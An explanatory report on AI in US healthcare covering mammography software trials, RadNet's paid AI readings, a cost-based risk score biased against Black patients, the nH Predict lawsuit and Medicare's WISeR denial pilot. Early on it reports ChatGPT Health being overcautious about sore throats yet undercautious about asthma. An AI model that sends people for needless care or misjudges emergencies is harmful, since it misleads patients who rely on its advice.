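If the chatbot tells someone with ketoacidosis to see a doctor tomorrow, the harm falls on that person, as it does when a nurse makes the same mistake. But a patient whose condition a nurse underestimates is already in the hospital, where staff may notice them getting worse, while a person at home may have nobody watching. The hospital that eventually treats that person may have a sicker patient and a longer stay, though it had no part in the chatbot's advice.

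The main risks to the company from a missed emergency are a lawsuit and bad publicity, while a false alarm costs it almost nothing. This should make the company cautious, though users may stop asking a chatbot that sends everyone to the hospital. ChatGPT Health's results in January don't fit a simple policy of caution, since it was too cautious about sore throats and not cautious enough about asthma.

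## Computer reading of mammograms

Since 1998, US radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays). The first kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), spread to most screening mammograms after Medicare began paying for it, but a very large study comparing mammograms read with and without CAD found that it didn't improve accuracy. The evidence for newer AI is much better. In a Swedish randomized trial, AI helped radiologists find 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. Most US insurers don't pay for the AI, so some imaging companies charge patients about $40.

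Unlike emergency patients, women who come for screening mammograms feel well. About 5 in 1,000 of these women have a breast cancer that doctors will diagnose within a year. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests, and most of these recalls are false alarms.

### How a Medicare fee spread the first software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them need a closer look. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress voted in 2000 to make Medicare cover it, and Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Use among older Medicare patients rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM: Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage*. By 2012, radiologists in a large research network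 used CAD on 83% of all screening mammograms.

The payment probably caused much of this growth, though clinics were also replacing film with digital images in those years, which made the software easier to run. Manufacturers thought the payment mattered enough to lobby Congress for it. Congress had closed its technology-assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to tell it whether CAD worked.

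Medicare paid $19.13 per mammogram for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2003. By 2015 its rate had fallen to about $7, but many private insurers paid more than $20, and total spending on CAD came to over $400 million a year. Hospitals, imaging centers and their radiologists earned the fee on every mammogram they ran through the software, whether or not it helped them find anything.

### More recalls, then no effect at all

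In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of community clinics that had adopted CAD. More women had abnormal results and more had biopsies, but the number of cancers found did not rise significantly. Specificity fell because most of the extra abnormal results were in healthy women. The radiologists' overall accuracy also fell, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, so greater caution alone can't explain these results.

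In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still argued that CAD would become increasingly important if designers fixed its problems. Pooled results from several studies were also more favorable to CAD. They implied that using it on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers, but would also lead to 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women.

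That is about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer, which many patients might accept. At Medicare's 2003 rate, the fees for those 100,000 women would total $1.9 million, or about $38,000 per extra cancer. If clinics received another $200 for follow-up imaging after each false alarm, that would add only $238,000. Clinics therefore had far more to gain from the fee than from the extra recalls. Women went through the worry and the needless biopsies, and they and their insurers paid for the follow-up.

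A larger study then found that CAD did not increase cancer detection. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, including 495,818 that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, where several of the researchers worked, reported that CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
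|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Noninvasive cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Sensitivity of 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The extra recalls in Fenton's study had also disappeared. Radiologists may have learned to ignore the software. For every 1,000 screening mammograms a radiologist read, CAD made about 3,000 false marks, and about 5 of the women had cancer. Dismissing nearly all the marks would prevent unnecessary recalls but also make the software useless.

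The last row of the table is more worrying. Lehman suspected that some radiologists relied on CAD too much and passed over suspicious areas that it hadn't marked. But these 107 radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, probably about 230 of them from women with cancer, and they may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. So the study is good evidence that CAD didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

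An editorial published with the study called on Medicare to stop paying for CAD. The separate payment ended in 2017, and the billing codes for mammograms now include CAD when a clinic uses it. A clinic receives the same amount with or without the software.

### The Swedish trial of modern AI

Modern AI learns to recognize patterns that accompany cancer by training on large numbers of past mammograms. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested one such system, Transpara, in Sweden's national screening program. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

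In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists made every decision, but they could see the score and, for the riskier mammograms, the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with two years of follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

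| Measure | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Changing the threshold alone could not have produced this result.

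ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. This result is less certain than the publicity suggested, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists on this measure, but not that it was better.

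### Why Sweden's savings don't carry over

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, while US clinics usually have one. The Swedish program saved 48,444 readings mainly by dropping the second reading for low-risk women, which US clinics usually can't do because they have only one. Even with AI, the Swedish program averaged 1.15 readings per woman, compared with the usual single reading in the United States without AI.

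The two systems therefore have different incentives to adopt AI. A public program that has two radiologists read each mammogram can use AI to save radiologists' time while finding more cancers. A US clinic that adds AI to a single reading takes on a new expense and gives its radiologist more to review. American women might still gain more than Swedish women did, since the software could catch some of what a second radiologist would have seen. MASAI did not test this, because it had no group with a single radiologist and no AI.

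American radiologists also have a much lower threshold for recalling women. In Lehman's study they recalled about 9% of women, and only about one in 24 of those recalled had cancer. The recall rate in MASAI's Swedish control group was 2%. Software that adds few false alarms in Sweden might add more in US clinics, or it might help radiologists there avoid some of the many false alarms they already raise. US clinics also screen women more often and increasingly use 3D mammograms.

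When the software and a lone radiologist disagree, no colleague automatically settles the matter. In *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), breast radiologist Wendie Berg finds it hardest to know what to do with a mark where she sees nothing wrong. Manisha Bahl, also a breast radiologist, uses an ultrasound program that may recommend a biopsy of a lump because it lacks the information that the lump has been stable for a year. Her department doesn't save the program's output, since radiologists would then have to justify each disagreement. Berg favors saving it, partly so that clinics can check the software as it changes and partly because of possible lawsuits.

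### The US trial

In January 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The main US trial, PRISM, began in October 2025 and runs until March 2030, according to Decentrialz's *A trial comparing screening mammography with and without assistance from artificial intelligence*. PRISM will cover about 400,000 mammograms at six medical centers in five states.

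PRISM uses the same software as MASAI but compares a single radiologist using AI with a single radiologist working without it. A computer assigns each mammogram to be read with or without AI before the radiologist opens it, so radiologists can't use the software only for difficult cases. The main outcomes are cancers found and women recalled. In UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, cites CAD as the reason for testing AI before insurers decide whether to cover it.

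Milch calls interval cancers one of the most important measures, but even PRISM may be too small to show whether computer reading reduces them. In Lehman's study, doctors diagnosed about 0.7 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the year after a normal mammogram. At that rate, each half of the trial would have about 140. A 12% reduction would mean 17 fewer, a difference that chance could easily produce.

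### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Further tests usually show when a recall was a false positive. Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused harm, because it grows too slowly or the woman will die of something else first. Since doctors treat almost every cancer they find, they can't tell which patients they treated needlessly. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery, radiation and years of worry, and believe that the mammogram saved her life.

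Overdiagnosis also makes screening look more accurate. Each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct alarm, so it raises sensitivity and the share of recalls that lead to a cancer diagnosis. CAD may have caused some overdiagnosis, since radiologists who used it found more noninvasive cancers but no more invasive ones.

The MASAI results may also include overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly identical. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. The rest would either have appeared later or never have caused harm.

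If all 65 were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77% and eliminate more than half of its advantage. This is an extreme case, because many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at that screening, and the results would help show how much of the increase was early detection.

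The types of cancer in each group make it unlikely that AI mainly found harmless disease, though the numbers are small. Of the 23 extra noninvasive cancers in the AI group, 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and none of the increase was low-grade. The AI group also had 43 interval cancers of more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That argument is weak because an overdiagnosed cancer can also be small, invasive and confined to the breast.

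Hospitals have little financial reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Under fee-for-service payment, a hospital earns as much from treating a harmless cancer as from treating a dangerous one, and neither the patient nor the insurer can tell afterward whether the operation was needed.

### The $40 offer at the front desk

A KFF Health News reporter who arrived for a mammogram at a Manhattan clinic was asked whether she would like to pay $40 for an AI analysis. She had no idea how to evaluate the offer and declined, as she explains in KFF Health News' *Mammography AI Can Cost Patients Extra. Is It Worth It?*

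The clinic belonged to RadNet, a national chain of imaging centers that owns the company that makes its AI. RadNet launched the service in 2023 at about $60 and later cut the price to $40. The company has said that 35% to 40% of women accept. Rayus Radiology also charges $40, and SimonMed charges $50, or $90 with an assessment of calcium in the breast arteries, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*.

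If 36% of 1,000 women accept the offer, the clinic takes in $14,400. At Medicare's last known CAD rate of about $7, it would have taken in $7,000 by using CAD for all 1,000. RadNet earned about $4 million from the service in the first quarter of 2025.

RadNet's Gregory Sorensen says the company would rather have insurers pay. He notes that many centers once charged patients for 3D mammograms, which over 90% of insurers now cover. He also argues that radiologists can't take on the extra work without pay. Massachusetts General Hospital's practices use AI without charging for it. Lehman, who works there, objects that only women who can afford the fee get the better reading. Sorensen replies that few women have called cost a barrier and that many women in poorer areas accept the offer. However, even when many women in an area accept, those with the least money can still be left out.

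### Why 21% more cancers is not the effect of AI

In a RadNet study of 747,604 women at ten practices over one year, those who paid for the company's mammography AI service were 43% more likely to have a cancer found than those who did not, according to Radiology Business' *Women who pay for mammography AI see higher cancer detection rates* (2024). RadNet attributed 22 points of that difference to higher-risk women being more likely to pay, and the remaining 21 to the service.

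That remainder is accurate only if the adjustment fully captures the difference in risk. A woman may pay because her sister was just diagnosed with breast cancer or because she has noticed a change in her own breast, and the clinic's records may contain neither fact. For example, if higher risk accounted for 35 of the 43 points, the service would account for only 8.

The $40 covers both the software and a breast specialist's review of any mammogram on which the AI and the first radiologist disagree. The review may account for some of the extra cancers detected, and a clinic that bought only the software might miss them.

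Women who paid were also recalled about 21% more often, so radiologists may have found some of the extra cancers by using a lower threshold for recall. A larger share of these women's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, which a lower threshold alone wouldn't explain. But if the women who paid were at higher risk, the same pattern would appear even if the service did nothing.

A later RadNet study covered more than 579,000 women at 109 sites (Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (2025)). Screening with the service found 21.6% more cancers, and the company says recalls stayed at a normal level. This is more encouraging, but the study again tested the software and the specialist together, and it did not assign women at random.

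Suppose the service does find 21% more cancers. At the detection rate in Lehman's study, a woman who pays $40 has about a 1 in 1,160 chance that it will find a cancer her radiologist would otherwise have missed. The fees come to about $46,000 per extra cancer found. That may be a reasonable price, but CAD looked slightly cheaper by the same calculation before Lehman's study found that it detected no additional cancers.

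### The bill after a recall

Until recently, many insurers treated the tests after a recall as diagnosis instead of screening, so a woman whose mammogram was free could owe part of the bill for a false alarm. Since January 2026, most private plans have had to cover the extra imaging and biopsy results she needs to complete the screening, at no charge if she stays in network. The rule doesn't apply to traditional Medicare, under which a woman still pays her yearly deductible and 20% of the approved price for a follow-up mammogram (Gounder, 2026, *HHS breast cancer screening plan*). If that price is $200 and she has already met the deductible, she owes $40, the same as RadNet's fee.

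These charges can also lead to missed cancers by deterring women from follow-up tests. In a 2022 survey that Gounder cites, more than one in five women said a deductible would keep them from returning for more tests. Screening finds about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but doctors can confirm them only if the women return. If a fifth of recalled women stayed away, about 0.8 of those cancers would go undiagnosed, nearly as many as the 0.9 that RadNet's service might add. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but free follow-up could plausibly matter as much as better software.

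The new rule also changes who pays for AI's false alarms. A privately insured woman can pay RadNet $40 for a more sensitive reading, and if it leads to a needless recall, her insurer pays for the tests. The clinic earns money from both the reading and the tests. So insurers have a new reason to ask whether a program raises or lowers recalls before covering it.

Women who want an MRI after a normal mammogram have less protection. The federal rule doesn't specify whether plans must cover an MRI for a woman whose dense breast tissue can hide tumors, so coverage depends on her plan and state. *Her Breast MRI Was Approved* (Sausser, 2026) describes a patient with a family history of cancer who was billed for an MRI that her insurer had approved. Some insurers cover more than the law requires. Highmark has announced full coverage of breast MRIs and diagnostic breast studies for members in four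 states, according to DenseBreast-info's *Insurance Coverage Updates*.

The free-screening rule doesn't cover cancer treatment, so a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may owe much more than a woman with a false alarm.

### Coverage at the end of 2026

Practices still have no general way to bill insurers for AI reading, although Medicare pays separately for some other AI tools. Billing an insurer normally requires a code, and the codes for mammograms already include computer-aided detection (CAD). According to AHRA's *AI in Radiology Coding Compliance and the Road Ahead*, the main question is whether a program's analysis is a separate service or part of the scan. If AI reading is only a better form of CAD, insurers can argue that they already pay for it.

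In May 2026, radiology societies asked the panel that maintains US billing codes to create Category III codes for AI programs that use medical images to estimate cancer risk. These are temporary codes for new technology and don't guarantee payment. The panel told the societies to refine the proposals and resubmit them at a later meeting, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). In October 2026, the radiologist Amy Patel was still warning in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026) that the lack of reimbursement could widen gaps in access.

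A few organizations pay for AI readings without waiting for a billing code. In July 2025, three Southern California medical groups agreed to reimburse RadNet for its AI service and include it in their members' benefits. RadNet (2025) says the network they belong to manages the care of nearly 600,000 people. Capitation is common for such groups in California, so they bear the cost of extra recalls but may save on treatment if they find cancers earlier. RadNet also agreed to contact members who are due for a mammogram, which could be worth paying for even if the AI added little.

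## Risk scores used by insurers

Insurers use risk scores to decide who gets extra help and what care to cover. Under capitation, an insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so a score that misses a patient in need can save it money, at least until the patient gets worse. A hospital paid for each service has the opposite interest, because it loses income whenever an insurer refuses to pay.

The clearest evidence of error concerns a care-management score that predicted spending instead of illness and so overlooked many sick Black patients. UnitedHealth allegedly used another tool, nH Predict, to end nursing-home coverage too early, but most of the evidence comes from an ongoing lawsuit. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, technology companies earn money by turning down requests for treatment. Use of the targeted treatments fell by 15% to 20%, but nobody yet knows how much of the missing care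 was necessary.

### A score that predicted spending

Many health systems offer care management, such as a dedicated nurse and extra appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so health systems use software to choose among patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial program at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients.

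The program used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients for care management if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Sick people usually need more care, so cost rises with illness, but it understates how sick Black patients are relative to White patients. Care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer access to care explains part of the gap, and doctors may also treat Black patients differently.

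Suppose a White patient with four chronic illnesses costs $12,000 a year, and a Black patient with the same four costs $10,200. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the White patient higher. If the cut-off is $12,000, the Black patient might qualify only after developing a fifth illness. The real gap was about this size. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

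A hospital could easily have missed the problem. If it had checked the score against its own patients' bills for the next year, it would have found the score about equally accurate for both groups. Counting the patients selected would also have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, which made the program seem to favor them, but they were so much sicker on average that their share should have been even higher.

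The researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program would predict patients' health that accurately. When the researchers trained a new program to predict active chronic illnesses, 26.7% of the patients it ranked in the top 3% were Black, compared with 14.1% for a version trained to predict total cost. Changing what the program predicts would therefore remove only part of the gap.

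Even a payer that cared only about money would have had a reason to predict avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, instead of total cost. It might defend the original score on the ground that expensive patients offer the largest savings, and that it loses little money in the short run by overlooking a very ill person who rarely sees a doctor. But total cost includes expenses that a nurse can't do much to reduce, such as planned operations. A version of the score that predicted avoidable costs selected a group that was 21.0% Black.

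The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Press reports identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that the cost score was only one of several things customers should consider, along with the doctor's expertise. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the company's data, so it doesn't show how many health systems went on to use the new target.

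### Predicting the length of a nursing-home stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan a fixed amount per member, so the plan usually saves money by ending the stay sooner.

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. It comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought for roughly $2.5 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

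Such an estimate can help a family prepare for the patient's return home, but it is a poor limit on coverage. If similar patients typically need 17 days, many will need more. A patient may need longer because of a slow-healing wound or steep stairs at home, which the database may not record.

Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied only to the average stay, staff would have to offset each patient who stayed longer than predicted with others who left early. Medical predictions are rarely that accurate. If actual stays matched the estimates so closely, staff were most likely using the estimates to decide when coverage ended, which would make the program appear accurate.

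Suppose a day in a nursing home costs the plan $500, so ending coverage five days early saves $2,500. If the patient returns to the hospital, the plan pays about $17,000, roughly what traditional Medicare and its patients pay for an average stay. The plan saves money unless ending coverage early sends an additional 15% of patients back to the hospital. This calculation leaves out falls at home, a daughter who has to stop working, and any nursing-home bills the family pays.

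### The case against UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm calculated that he needed no more. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the proposed class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states.

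The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment despite knowing the tool was unreliable. It also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says that the tool is a guide to help caregivers plan, that coverage is based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the suit has no merit. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how staff used the estimate. A tool whose estimates staff treat as limits could hurt patients more than a less accurate one that doctors feel free to ignore.

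In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and its duty to deal with them in good faith. The families argue that the plan's documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. According to Potter, UnitedHealth had to turn over internal information by late September 2026. The allegations remain unproven.

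Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The rule is hard to enforce from outside because a reviewer who always follows the estimate can still write that the decision was based on the patient's chart.

### What denials and appeals can show

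The 90% in the complaint covers only denials that patients appealed, though people often quote it as the tool's error rate. If 1,000 patients lose coverage and 0.2% appeal, two successful appeals are almost no evidence about the other 998 denials. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a relative who can handle the paperwork, and many with equally strong cases may be too ill to try. An independent review of a random sample of denials would avoid this problem.

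Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans have the same weakness, though many more patients appeal. These plans commonly require prior authorization (approval before a service). In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

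Those reversals amount to about 9% of all denials, which would be the insurers' error rate if every unappealed denial was correct. The error rate would be 81% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. A reversal can also mean that the first request lacked a document, so even the 9% may include denials that were reasonable when the insurer made them.

Insurers' denial rates are hard to compare because some insurers require approval for many more services than others. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests per member by the share denied gives denials per member, which ranks insurers differently than denial rates do.

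| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate of the large insurers, but its members received about as many denials as Humana's or Elevance's. An insurer that requires prior approval for routine care will approve most requests, which lowers its denial rate without helping patients.

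Those totals include every kind of service. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined requests for care after a hospital stay in its 2024 report *Refusal of Recovery*. UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing-home care rose about ninefold between 2019 and 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealth and CVS denied requests for care after a hospital stay at about three times their overall rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

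These figures don't depend on who chose to appeal, so they are better evidence than the 90% figure, but they can't show how many denials were wrong or whether nH Predict caused the increase. Doctors usually request prior authorization before care starts, whereas the Lokken family's dispute was about when care ended. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its practices and ignored Medicare rules that require closer scrutiny of this care.

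A high denial rate doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer is putting profit first. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, even though it pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews and gives them no share of the savings. It requires approval for only a few services, many with a history of overuse, so a higher denial rate is to be expected. Only 28.7% of appeals in traditional Medicare succeeded in 2022, far below the rate in Medicare Advantage. The contractors may have made better initial decisions, or the appeals process may have been tougher.

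### WISeR's rules

Prior authorization used to be rare in traditional Medicare. In 2023 it applied to less than 1% of spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On January 1, 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

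CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) assigns each state to a technology company, which uses AI and clinicians to check requests for approval against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company should normally answer a request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Emergency department services are exempt from these reviews.

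A doctor or hospital can also earn an exemption of at least a year by submitting ten or more requests and having 90% of them approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Washington's reviewer exempts those with an average of 80% or higher, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*.

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. For each denial that stands, CMS pays

fee = *A* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*,

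where *A* is Medicare's average spending in the area when a patient receives the service, *d* is the share of claims for it that Medicare already denied before the pilot, and *q* is a quality multiplier that depends on the company's accuracy and speed, among other things. If *A* is $1,000 and *d* is 10%, the fee is $225 for a company with a good quality score.

The quality multiplier never falls below 90%, so the worst-scoring company would still receive $202.50. It could offset the penalty by increasing its paid denials by a little over 11%. CMS can impose stronger penalties, including withholding payment and removing a company from the pilot.

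The company also loses its fee if the doctor wins on appeal or gets the request approved on resubmission within 120 days, and it must pay for the extra reviews itself. If reviewing a resubmission costs the company $50, denying a request is still profitable unless the chance of a reversal is above 82%. This safeguard works only if doctors appeal or resubmit. Resubmitting is easier than filing a formal appeal, so doctors may do it more often than Medicare Advantage patients appeal, but each attempt takes staff time that Medicare doesn't pay for.

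CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes further protections, including regular audits and a rule that a licensed clinician must review every denial. The value of that review depends on how carefully the clinician reads the file. Potter also describes a lawsuit alleging that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at about one per second. The audits are important because WISeR's clinicians work with companies that earn a fee when the clinicians agree with a denial.

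### A drop in treatment and a backlog of requests

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. During the first six months of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so a general decline in medical care in those states is unlikely to explain the drop.

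Software alerts about scan orders had a much smaller effect, reducing targeted orders by about 6% at Aurora. Doctors can dismiss those alerts, but a WISeR denial stops Medicare from paying.

The effect on traditional Medicare patients was probably larger than 15%, because the records also included people with other insurance. If half the injections normally went to patients under WISeR and nothing changed for the others, a 15% overall drop would mean a 30% drop for the WISeR patients.

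Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three, possibly because companies worked through their backlogs or doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The researchers can't yet say whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

It is also unclear how much of the drop came from AI. Having to ask permission can discourage a doctor even if the reviewer would say yes. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio's requests, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained records of this plan by suing CMS. Elsewhere, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

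The same records show long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS told New Jersey's contractor in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Arizona's contractor had sent no letters. It blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

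Doctors in Ohio told CMS through a feedback form that patients were crying in pain while they waited. Doctors with bad experiences are the most likely to respond, so these accounts show that delays hurt some patients but not how many. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients once received within about two weeks. The sample is small and the hospitals have an interest in the answer, but CMS's own letters make serious delays easy to believe.

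Medicare's savings will also be hard to measure. On the day the pilot began, CMS cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to reduce spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health. Anyone who compared only spending before and after that day would credit WISeR with savings from the price cut.

### Whose interest the opposition serves

Hospitals and doctors have financial reasons to oppose reviews like WISeR's whether or not patients benefit from the treatment. The table shows what each party gains or loses when a doctor requests treatment under fee-for-service.

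| Company's decision | Patient | Hospital or doctor | Reviewing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves useful treatment | Gets better | Earns a payment | Earns no fee |
| Denies useful treatment | Stays ill or in pain | Loses a payment, or spends time trying again | Earns a fee unless the doctor wins a reversal |
| Approves useless treatment | Takes a needless risk and may owe part of the bill | Earns a payment | Earns no fee |
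| Denies useless treatment | Avoids the risk and the bill | Loses a payment | Earns a fee |

A hospital gains financially when an insurer approves a treatment, and the insurer gains when it denies one, regardless of the treatment's value. Only the patient's interest depends on whether the treatment helps. Complaints from hospitals and insurers are therefore not a reliable guide to how many denials are mistakes.

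Insurers initially denied requests totaling $3 billion in billed charges at the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, an executive told Modern Healthcare, according to a summary in The Hertel Report. Denials rose 7% in the first nine months of the chain's 2026 fiscal year. The $3 billion overstates the loss, because insurers usually pay much less than hospitals' listed charges and later reverse some denials. The figure covers insurer denials in general, so it is weak evidence about WISeR.

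Hospitals' interests match patients' more closely when the complaint is about delay. When an insurer is slow to approve a useful treatment, the patient stays in pain and the hospital has an empty appointment and more paperwork. Similarly, if a Medicare Advantage plan pays a hospital a fixed sum for a stay and takes four days to approve a nursing home, the patient loses four days of rehabilitation and the hospital provides four more days of care for no extra money. Some hospitals and doctors have left Medicare Advantage networks. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) connect these departures with AI-assisted denials. Leaving may put pressure on the insurer, but it also gives patients fewer places to go for care.

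The interests of patients and providers differ most over the treatments that WISeR targets. An older patient with back pain may be better off without an injection that wouldn't help, but the clinic loses its fee. A hospital that mainly wanted to protect patients could support strict reviews of such treatments, as long as the reviewer answered quickly and earned the same for approving as for denying. CMS already pays its regular contractors in a way that doesn't reward denials.

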